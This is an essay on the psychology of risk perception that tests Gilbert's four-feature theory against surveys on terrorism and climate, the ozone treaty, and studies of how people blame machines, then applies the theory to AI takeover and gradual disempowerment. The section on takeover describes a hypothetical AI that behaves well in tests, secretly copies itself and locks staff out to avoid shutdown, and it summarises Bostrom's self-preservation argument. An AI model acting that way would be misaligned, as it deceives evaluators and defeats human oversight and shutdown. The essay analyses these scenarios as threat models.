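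The second objection is that the argument oversimplifies psychology. Atkinson and Jacquet point out that many supposed barriers to action can also encourage it. Uncertainty about the future makes some people complacent and others cautious. The wish to conform keeps people driving where everyone drives, but it could also lead them to install solar panels where their neighbours have them. If a trait can push people either way, it does not by itself explain why they failed to act.

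Atkinson and Jacquet's third objection is that psychologists concentrate on individuals, and usually on households, when companies and governments matter more. They cite a review in which programmes to change how people use energy at home saved only 1 to 3 per cent on average. They also contrast the oil executives Lee Raymond, who increased ExxonMobil's opposition to climate policy and research, and John Browne of BP, who publicly accepted the science. Both men presumably had the same evolved brain, so evolution can't explain why their companies took different positions.

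Finally, they worry that people who think inaction is natural will excuse it or give up. In the research on prejudice that they cite, people were less willing to punish discrimination when told that it came from automatic mental processes, and those who learned that stereotyping is common expressed more stereotypes themselves. People might react similarly to headlines saying that our brains cannot cope with climate change, though this is an extrapolation. Even if repeating Gilbert's claim has these effects, the claim could still be true.

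Atkinson and Jacquet concede that few social scientists think the psychological barriers are insurmountable, and that many also mention political and economic ones. Their criticism therefore applies better to newspaper articles, including Gilbert's, than to much of the academic work. But they make a good case that psychology alone cannot explain why some countries and parties do so much more about climate change than others.

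### From concern to priority and action

A defender of Gilbert could accept all of Pew's figures. Pew names a threat and asks people to rate it, which requires no sacrifice and doesn't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. The defender could argue that Gilbert's claim is about how easily a threat alarms people, and how readily they then make it a priority and act on it. Gilbert moved towards this view in Athens, where he granted that people do worry about warming.

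American surveys of priorities give the defender some support. In January 2024, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2024) that defending against terrorism should be a top priority for the president and Congress. Only strengthening the economy ranked higher. Climate change ranked near the bottom. It had ranked little higher in January 2021, when Axios (2021) reported that 38 per cent called it a top priority, making it 15th of 19 issues.

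One can estimate how readily concern becomes priority by dividing one share by the other:

conversion rate = share calling it a top priority / share calling it a major threat.

The conversion rate for terrorism is 63 / 61, or about 1.0, using figures from 2024 and 2025. For climate change it is 38 / 58, or about 0.66, using figures from 2021 and 2020. At the climate change rate, only about 40 per cent of Americans would call terrorism a top priority. This estimate is rough, because the surveys in each pair took place about a year apart and people could name as many top priorities as they liked, but the pattern is the one the defender predicts.

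Dislike of the remedies could produce the same pattern. Hardly anyone opposes defending the country against terrorism, whereas in the 2024 survey 12 per cent of Americans said the government should not deal with climate change at all. For most of the other issues, no more than 3 per cent said this. Views on climate change also differ by party. Pew Research Center's *Growing shares of Republicans rate immigration and terrorism as top priorities* (2024) reports that 59 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans called climate change a top priority.

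Age makes an even larger difference to how people prioritise terrorism. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of people aged 65 and over called it a top priority, but only 35 per cent of those under 30 did. The younger group were at most seven years old in September 2001. Old and young have the same evolved brain, so Sunstein's availability heuristic explains this gap better than Gilbert's features do. But older people also gave a higher priority to immigration and illegal drugs, so memories of the attacks may not be the only reason.

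Terrorism has since lost much of its lead in the United States. In April 2026, 39 per cent of Americans called climate change a very big problem for the country, 38 per cent said the same of international terrorism and 36 per cent of domestic terrorism, compared with 73 per cent for the cost of health care (Gracia and Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Among people under 30, 46 per cent called climate change a very big problem and 23 per cent said so of international terrorism.

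These people rated each problem separately, so their answers still measure concern. Making people choose between problems shows their priorities more clearly. Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, asked Americans to pick the three most serious issues facing the country. In 2026, 14.5 per cent picked climate change, down from 26.4 per cent in 2024, and 10.5 per cent picked national security, down from 20.1 per cent. National security covers more than terrorism, but fewer people chose it than chose climate change in both years. Gilbert's defender would expect people forced to choose to pick the threat with an enemy. Some people who worry about terrorism may have picked crime instead, so the result is suggestive at best.

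American climate policy has changed far more than public concern has. In August 2022, Congress passed the country's largest climate law, which relied heavily on tax credits and so hid much of its cost from voters. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes how President Trump's administration has since quickly reversed many climate policies, although more than half of Americans still called climate change at least a moderately big problem. The share who called it a major threat was 54 per cent in 2022 and 51 per cent in 2025. Laws can change without much change in how worried people are, which is a reason for caution in treating the laws of 2001 as a measure of public alarm.

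The defender's best evidence may be that many people seem ready to fight an enemy again despite regretting the last war. The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* reports a poll in which roughly six in ten Americans said they would support a military response to another major attack, although 48 per cent thought the war in Afghanistan had not been worth its toll. But the comparison is incomplete without evidence of what people would give up to prevent another deadly heatwave.

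The reply does answer Atkinson and Jacquet's suggestion that most people care more about climate change than terrorism, because rating a threat as major is only one kind of caring. But it makes Gilbert's theory harder to test. If low concern about warming supports the theory and high concern doesn't count against it, surveys of concern can't refute it. Defenders would have to say in advance which measure of concern they mean and allow for the cost of the remedies.

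An experiment could do both by giving people a fixed budget and two dangers with the same expected death toll, one from an enemy and one from the weather, and telling them that each dollar would prevent as many deaths from either. If people divided the money equally, the result would refute both Gilbert's original theory and the defender's version of it. If they spent most of it on the enemy, they would show the bias Gilbert described, and neither cost nor likelihood could explain their choice.

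### The ozone hole

Governments have sometimes acted fast against a danger that had no enemy behind it. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above their station was vanishing every spring. Less than two and a half years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. They later agreed to phase it out, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

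The ozone hole had at most two of Gilbert's features. Nobody was trying to destroy the ozone layer, and using a spray deodorant violated no moral rule. The danger was partly near, because the hole already existed, but most of the expected cancers were decades away. The ozone had been thinning for years, so the hole was sudden mainly in that its discovery surprised people. Warming is similar in many of these ways.

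Gilbert could reply that the ozone hole appeared suddenly, whereas warming is gradual. That may have helped bring about the 1987 treaty, although scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. It can't explain the American ban of 1978, when ozone loss was still a forecast by chemists and had none of the four features.

Cost is a more convincing explanation. A few companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and no company could offer a cheap replacement for all three. The ozone treaty therefore met Sunstein's condition that action should seem affordable, but Kyoto did not.

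Skin cancer may also have made the danger easy to picture, and officials and companies did much of the bargaining, so the treaty is weak evidence of how alarmed the public was. But it shows that governments can act on an unintended danger when the remedy is cheap enough. The high cost of giving up fossil fuels could have delayed climate policy even if warming had frightened people as much as terrorism did.

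## How AI risk scores on the four features

AI risk has no single score on Gilbert's list, because researchers worry about at least two different disasters. In one, a misaligned AI seizes control from people. In another, *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI takes over economic, cultural and political roles, without any single hostile system. A takeover has some of the features of a terrorist attack, while gradual disempowerment has hardly any of them and may be even harder to notice than global warming.

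### Takeover by a misaligned AI

Suppose a company tells an AI system to run its data centres as cheaply as possible. The system works out that the staff might switch it off, which would stop it from saving money. So it behaves well during tests, secretly copies itself to computers elsewhere, and then locks the staff out. People who fear an AI takeover worry about the same behaviour on a far larger scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarizes the usual scenario as an abrupt attempt to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deception.

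The system in this example locks people out deliberately, so a takeover has an agent, at least for those who accept that a machine can be one. But its goal is to keep costs low, and it harms people only as a means to that, which puts it somewhere between the company with the leaking tanker and the saboteur. Experiments on this kind of harm have had mixed results. Readers thought a pay cut did more damage when the boss had used it to make his employees work harder, but the volunteers in London felt no extra pain when a partner gave them shocks to spare himself. A machine that harms people to get a job done may therefore alarm them less than a terrorist who hates them. The boss and the partner were also human, and people may judge a machine's intentions differently.

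A takeover would probably seem immoral too, because the system would deceive people who trust it. Someone who thinks a machine can't do wrong could still be angry with its builders, as people are with oil companies, particularly if the builders knew about the danger.

How near an AI takeover seems depends on whose forecast people believe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) discusses two publications from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi reads both as claiming that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. El Louadi disputes this claim, and readers who are persuaded may expect a takeover much later or never. Even a takeover ten years away would not be near in Gilbert's sense.

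AI risk has so far been sudden only in predictions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that conventional accounts of AI catastrophe describe sudden, large-scale takeovers by AI systems. Americans reacted to the attacks of September 2001 after watching them happen, but they can only imagine an AI takeover. Until one starts, they may see only software that gets a little better with each version.

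### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A woman can buy a coffee because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Less money then goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to sell what workers want.

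Governments would come under similar pressure. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers depends less on its citizens, and may listen to them less, as some oil-rich states already do. Kulveit and colleagues think that paying everyone an income wouldn't solve this problem, because people would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. In the worst case, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford what they need to live.

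A gradual loss of control to AI does not require a hostile agent. Kulveit and colleagues write that it needs no "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions can drive it by following their own incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies it as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single one behind it.

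Most of the steps would also look harmless or even kind, such as a hospital buying software that reads scans better than its doctors. A few would provoke outrage, such as a profitable company replacing its staff with software. But the staff would blame the company, and its competitors would probably keep buying the software.

As with global warming, the process may already have begun while the worst lies ahead. Kulveit and colleagues point out that algorithms already recommend products and that some people have AI romantic partners. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. He placed 80 per cent of that probability between 2030 and 2040, which implies a 40 per cent chance of a handover in that decade, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. This is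 one researcher's guess, but it would make the danger nearer than the worst of global warming. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of a gradual handover assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled, the handover would come later.

Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, so people could get used to it as they seem to get used to unusual weather. Suppose AI takes over another 2 per cent of important decisions every year, and people compare the present with five years ago. They will always see a rise of 10 percentage points, even after thirty years, when AI makes 60 per cent of the decisions. But the final stage may be faster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

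In one respect, a gradual loss of human influence to AI is harder to notice than global warming. Heatwaves are unpleasant, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth could hide the loss of influence. In their simplified model, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so people might welcome the early stages.

| Feature | Takeover by a misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment | Global warming |
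|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Partly: an agent pursues its goals, perhaps without malice | No: companies, states and users follow their own interests | No: people burn fuel for heat and power |
| Immoral | Partly: the AI deceives people, and its makers may be reckless | Weakly: most steps look useful | Weakly: some companies misled the public |
| Near in time | Disputed: within a decade, much later or never | Partly: it may have begun, with the worst to come | Partly: it has begun, with the worst to come |
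| Sudden | Yes, but only once it happens | No, though it could end in a collapse | No |

Gilbert's argument therefore predicts that people will be calm about gradual disempowerment, as it does for warming. For a takeover, the prediction depends on how the four features combine, which his essay doesn't specify. If an agent with bad intentions is enough to cause alarm, a takeover should frighten people almost as much as terrorism does. If each feature adds some alarm, a takeover should fall somewhere between terrorism and warming. If people react only when all four are present, they should be as calm about a takeover as about warming, because a takeover is neither clearly malicious nor clearly near. Public reactions to the risk of a takeover could help show which version is right, whereas calm about gradual disempowerment would fit all three.

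Even great alarm about an AI takeover would not prove that people are alarmed because the AI is an agent. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that two qualities accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. One was dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic and beyond control, and the other was how unfamiliar and poorly understood the hazard seemed. A takeover would rank high on both, even for someone who pictured the AI as a runaway machine with no intentions.

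### Skynet and the Siberian tiger

Some writers think AI already frightens people more than it should. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that a threat can have charisma, the sociologist Max Weber's term for the quality that makes people treat a leader as having superhuman powers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, and they contrast it with climate change, which has no charisma. Conservation has a similar problem, since people care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

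Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of growing worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a report that warming is speeding up. An extrinsic cause, such as a popular film, makes people worry more without giving them new evidence. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities are a reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but they suspect that much of our worry about it comes from Skynet and makes us worry less about the climate.

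Agar and Vilaça say they do not assess how likely a dangerous superintelligence is or how soon it might arrive, so their argument can't show that this worry is excessive. Suppose the danger deserves 40 units of worry. If the evidence has produced 10 units and films have added 20, people still worry too little, even though two thirds of their worry comes from films. Agar and Vilaça accept this reasoning about global warming. They write that a film could bring worry about the climate closer to the right level without offering any evidence, and they mention the suggestion that *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which an ice age arrives abruptly, did so. The *Terminator* films might have done the same for worry about AI.

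A threat can have charisma without being an enemy. Agar and Vilaça also find charisma in cancer and in the fungus that nearly wipes out humanity in the television series *The Last of Us*, neither of which has intentions. Storytellers can give an impersonal hazard the features it lacks. Siddhartha Mukherjee called his bestselling book about cancer a biography, as if the disease were a person, and *The Day After Tomorrow* depicted climate change as sudden.

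### Human motives in machines

Some critics also say that people fear AI because they project human motives onto it. On this view, people assume that an intelligent machine would want power and resent those who control it, as humans often do. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular ideas about AI come from science fiction. One said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative machine minds seem vivid, but adds that researchers still need to test whether this influences public fears.

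The usual reply is that an AI would not have to be malicious to be dangerous, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The system in the data centre locks the staff out to save money, not because it resents them.

This reply works against the charge that fear of AI depends on imagining a machine that hates us, but it is less effective against a subtler version. Bostrom's argument assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues a stable goal, and someone used to dealing with ambitious people may find that easier to believe than the evidence warrants. Whether AI systems will be like this depends on how engineers build and train them, so we can't settle it by studying films or the psychology of fear.

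### Why people might stay calm

Others make the opposite complaint, that AI frightens people too little. They argue that the danger is so abstract, and sounds so much like fiction, that people say they accept it but carry on as before. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make perhaps the fullest case for this view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to demand AI regulation, and they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to achieve that.

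Trippenbach and colleagues point out that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. By contrast, when the television film *The Day After* showed a nuclear attack on the United States in 1983, viewers had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered cities burning in the Second World War. Trippenbach and colleagues were writing before the AI incidents of 2026, which may have made the danger somewhat less abstract.

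Agar and Vilaça think films like *The Terminator* make people worry too much about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues think they make people see an AI takeover as fiction, like superhero villains. Both could be right, because a film can make a danger seem both worse and less likely. Under the rule that multiplies likelihood by magnitude, the films could therefore either increase or reduce alarm overall.

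In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) had 4,800 Americans rate the likelihood and impact of various effects of AI separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely within ten years than harms such as bias and misinformation, which fits the idea that takeover sounds like fiction. More surprisingly, they thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as these everyday harms. Perhaps people have trouble picturing a catastrophe for humanity. The scale may also explain this result, since someone who gives widespread misinformation an 8 can rate a catastrophe only two points higher.

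Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 short statements about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four statements chosen at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Statements about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and statements about existential risk scored lowest. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

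This method measures priority by forcing people to choose. But it only ranks the messages against one another, so existential risk could come last even if all six themes alarm people. The ranking also doesn't measure whether people act on their concerns. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

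The results for messages about weapons of mass destruction slightly support Gilbert's view. These messages did better than those about existential risk, even though both concerned mass death and few Americans have personal experience of such weapons. This may be because somebody has to use a weapon. However, Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to worries about world events at the time, and the two sets of messages must have differed in other ways.

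Besides the lack of precedents, Trippenbach and colleagues offer two psychological explanations for the calm. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. This idea comes from terror management theory, and other researchers have had trouble reproducing several of the theory's main findings. The explanation also fits poorly with the better scores for weapons that can kill millions.

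The other explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability, on some measure, doubles every six months. In the first six months it rises from 1 to 2. Someone who expects the same increase every six months will predict a level of 11 after five years, but ten doublings take it to

2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Such a person would badly misjudge where AI is heading and might dismiss a warning as absurd. But she would easily notice that AI was changing, because its ability would quadruple every year. This makes fast progress in AI easier to notice than warming or the humming refrigerator.

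People's unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that they aren't afraid. A woman may believe that AI could kill everyone and still ask a chatbot to plan her holiday, because giving it up would do almost nothing to reduce the danger. A driver who worries about the climate is in much the same position. Her inaction would be stronger evidence if she could do something useful with reasonable effort.

### Whether worry runs out

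Extra fear of AI is easier to defend as a sensible false alarm if worry about one danger doesn't reduce worry about others. The error-cost rule justified running at a 1 in 1,001 chance of a lion only because a needless run does so little harm. If fear of AI made people neglect the climate, a false alarm might do 100 units of harm instead of 1. With a miss still at 1,000 units, the threshold for acting would rise to 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 1 in 11.

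Agar and Vilaça assume that it does. They rely on the *finite pool of worry*, a hypothesis by the psychologist Elke Weber. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, trace it to her work in the 1990s on why concern about the environment rises and falls. If *W* is the total worry a person has available, then

worry about AI + worry about the climate + all other worries = *W*,

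and more of one must mean less of the rest.

Even if this were strictly true, fear of Skynet might barely reduce worry about the climate. Suppose a man has 100 units of worry, of which 2 go to AI, 10 to the climate and 88 to his health, his job and everything else. He watches *The Terminator*, and his worry about AI rises to 7. The extra 5 units come from the other 98, and if each worry shrinks in proportion, the climate loses only 10 × 5 / 98, or about half a unit. The climate would lose much more if people kept a separate pool of worry for threats to humanity, but Agar and Vilaça give no evidence that they do.

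The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at once. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used it to separate worry from attention. They found that as people's attention to Covid-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention and that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Agar and Vilaça support their argument with a passage from earlier work by Elke Weber, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and that passage is also about attention.

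Evensen and colleagues found much the same in Britain. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions, people rated climate change as seriously as before. On the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Fifty-five per cent chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose Covid-19.

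Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent to 0.064 per cent. Tweets about Covid-19 made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, so adding them would have reduced the climate's share to no less than 0.142 per cent. People were talking about the climate less, though they thought it just as serious.

These results are inconclusive. Youth climate strikes and the Australian bushfires also took place between the two British surveys, and may have raised concern by as much as the pandemic lowered it. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review other studies with mixed results. Concern about the climate fell in Britain and the United States during the recession after 2008, and slightly in Norway during the pandemic, but it rose in several other European countries. Some psychologists even expect that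 anxiety about one threat can make others seem more worrying, an idea described in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*.

There is a similar dispute over which of AI's dangers deserve attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks today, and asks why people shouldn't care about both. Hoes and Gilardi tested the editorial's concern in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

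The catastrophic stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the stories also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, as one would expect if worry spreads. In the second, they rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the drop did not reappear.

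The experiments tested only part of what Agar and Vilaça claim. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, which is close to measuring worry but not the same. Five headlines are also much less exposure than decades of *Terminator* films. The findings concern different worries about AI, so they can't show whether fear of AI reduces worry about the climate.

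People also rated each risk separately, so they could rate all of them highly. A finite pool may matter more when they have to choose what to do first. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large survey experiment in which reminding Europeans of Covid-19 or Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policies, compared with messages about the climate alone. But support for policies can fall even if people worry about the climate as much as ever.

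The best argument for Agar and Vilaça's view may therefore be about attention. A parliament that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on flood defences, however worried its members are about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that attention to AI's present harms in public debate and policy had not fallen as talk of existential risk increased, and in some cases had grown. General excitement about AI may have drawn attention to both. If so, that attention must have come from other subjects, possibly including climate change.

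## Whether people see intention and blame in machines

Gilbert thinks people are alarmed by the intention to harm, so an AI can alarm them as an enemy would only if they believe it has goals and means them harm. Experiments suggest that people see some ability to plan in machines, but are less willing to see bad motives in them than in humans, and are often less outraged by what they do. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes people less afraid of a misaligned AI.

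### Planning without feeling

Psychologists often divide the abilities people see in other minds into planning and feeling. A machine that could plan but not feel would be an unusual enemy, because it could plot against people without resenting them.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each person rated half the list on scales from 0 to 100. One score, for planning, covered making plans and self-control. A second, for feeling, covered pain and pleasure. A third, for moral agency, covered how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

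| Average score | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, a game-playing program) | 94 |
| Feeling | 5 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (a self-driving Tesla) | 94 |

People thought the AIs were more capable of planning than of feeling, but not very capable of either. They thought an ant was better at planning and self-control than any of the AIs, and that ChatGPT could feel about as much as a rock.

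The result for Cicero is the most relevant to misaligned AI. Participants read that it negotiates and uses deceptive strategies to win the board game Diplomacy. They rated it the best planner of the 14 AIs, yet gave it a much lower score for moral agency than the Tesla. They may have been thinking about the damage each could do, since a car can kill someone, unlike a program that plays a board game. If so, what an AI controls matters more to people than its ability to scheme.

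People who use AI more see more of a mind in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative American sample thought ChatGPT had at least some conscious experience, and frequent users were more inclined to think so. This may be compatible with the comparison to a rock, because even a rating of 5 out of 100 for feeling attributes some feeling to ChatGPT. Seeing a mind in ChatGPT might also lead people to use it more. However, Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on planning and feeling after reading its answers to three prompts.

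Conversation probably has this effect because, until recently, only people could converse. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that a chatbot that seems to remember its users can appear to understand or care about them. The way companies present a product can strengthen this impression. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that calling a language model a companion changes which mental abilities people think it has.

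But a chatbot that seems to care about its users is the opposite of an enemy. These studies show that people can come to see more of a mind in a machine, though they provide little evidence on whether people would expect that mind to be hostile.

### The same discrimination by a person and by software

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told people about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its selection process gave their applications fewer stars than men's. In one version a human resources specialist awarded the stars, and in the other a self-learning algorithm did. The researchers based the story on a recruiting tool that Amazon had developed and scrapped.

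In the main experiment, with 770 Americans, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 at the specialist's actions and 61 at the algorithm's. People also rated the algorithm as less prejudiced, at 59 compared with 75 for the specialist. The difference in outrage disappeared once the analysis controlled for perceived prejudice, which suggests that people were less outraged by the algorithm because they saw less of a motive behind its actions.

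The researchers' first 240 participants showed no clear difference in outrage, so they recruited several hundred more. Adding participants after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. But five further experiments, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, found the same pattern for discrimination by sex, race or age.

Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the result. Bigman and colleagues also surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, who were slightly less outraged by an algorithm than by a man. The gap was widest among those who said they knew the most about AI.

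The Americans in the main experiment still saw a fair amount of intention even in software that sorts job applications. When asked whether the algorithm had intended not to hire women, they rated their agreement at an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 75 for the specialist.

One set of results contradicts the explanation about motives. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 people in total, in which participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This is a short conference abstract, so it deserves less weight than a full article, but one of its authors also led the studies that found the opposite. Small changes in the scenario may be enough to reverse the result.

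If outrage depends on seeing a motive, people should be more outraged by a machine that seems more human. Bigman and colleagues tested this with 737 participants, telling some that the hiring algorithm formed tastes and opinions like a person and others that it was a calculation tool. The human-like description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a machine more when it seems human, which may have cancelled out the effect of seeing a motive. If that is right, giving an AI a more human personality could make people see more intention in it without making them angrier when it does harm.

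### Judging machines by results

The book *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with 5,904 Americans on many situations, including hiring. Each participant read about actions by either a person or a machine, such as causing a car accident, plagiarizing or misusing a national flag. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

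Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind this. Let *H* be how harmful people think an action was and *I* how intentional they think it was. In simplified form, they condemn

- a machine in proportion to *H*;
- a person in proportion to *H* × *I*.

Suppose that condemnation is 0.5 × *H* for a machine and *H* × *I* for a person, where *H* is the harm and *I* is how intentional the action looks (the numbers are invented). A machine gets 4 points of condemnation for an action with a harm of 8, whether it looks accidental or deliberate. A person gets 0.8 points if it looks accidental (*I* = 0.1) and 7.2 if it looks deliberate (*I* = 0.9). People will therefore condemn the machine more after an accident and the person more after a deliberate wrong.

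The evidence for this pattern is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, but mostly inferred the role of intention by comparing many stories. A story about a deliberate wrong differs from one about a car accident in ways other than intention, and these might also affect people's judgement.

If both sets of findings are right, they weaken Gilbert's argument as applied to AI in separate ways. Bigman and colleagues found that people see less intention in a machine than in a human, and Hidalgo and colleagues found that the intention people do see adds little to their condemnation. Let *i* be the intention people see in a machine and *w* the weight they give it, each as a fraction of its value for a human. The extra outrage due to intention is then *i* × *w* times what a human enemy would provoke. In the hiring experiment, *i* was 54 / 75, or about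 0.7. If *w* were a half, which is a guess, an AI would provoke about a third of the extra outrage that a human would.

The two sets of findings differ on physical harm, though. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged humans more harshly than machines for unfairness, as Bigman and colleagues would expect, but judged machines more harshly for physical harm. People who fear a takeover by a misaligned AI are afraid of being killed or overpowered, so the results on hiring may not predict their reaction well. But greater anger at a machine that injures someone would not support Gilbert's argument either, because Hidalgo and colleagues found that differences in perceived intention didn't explain it.

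These experiments are also several years old, and people who pictured a program sorting applications in 2021 may judge an AI that talks to them and acts on its own quite differently. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, reason that people apply different models of the mind to humans and machines, so they would judge a more human-like machine more as they judge a human. If they are right, intention will matter more as AI improves, although making the hiring algorithm seem human did not increase outrage.

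### Autonomy and threat

Outrage at what a machine has done is different from fear of what it might do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to fear in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. Some read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. In one example, it gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that it could do nothing until somebody switched it on. The researchers also varied whether Corion could feel. Participants then rated how much they agreed with several statements, including one that AI may harm future generations.

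People rated the independent Corion at 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the dependent one at 12, so the description worked. They also rated the independent Corion about 30 points higher for its ability to sense and feel, though the text hadn't mentioned feelings. People may find it hard to imagine a machine that has its own goals but no inner life.

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but only slightly. The first, with 254 people, found a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. One can put the other two on the same scale with the approximation

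*d* ≈ 2 × √(*F* / *df*),

where *F* is the reported test statistic and *df* is roughly the number of participants. With 741 people, *F* was 10.44, so *d* was about 0.24. With 1,451 people it was 4.10, which gives about 0.11. The largest experiment is the most precise, so the true effect of this description may be very small.

Telling people that Corion had feelings made AI seem more harmful in one experiment and had no effect in the next two. This fits poorly with the idea that people fear a machine because it might resent them.

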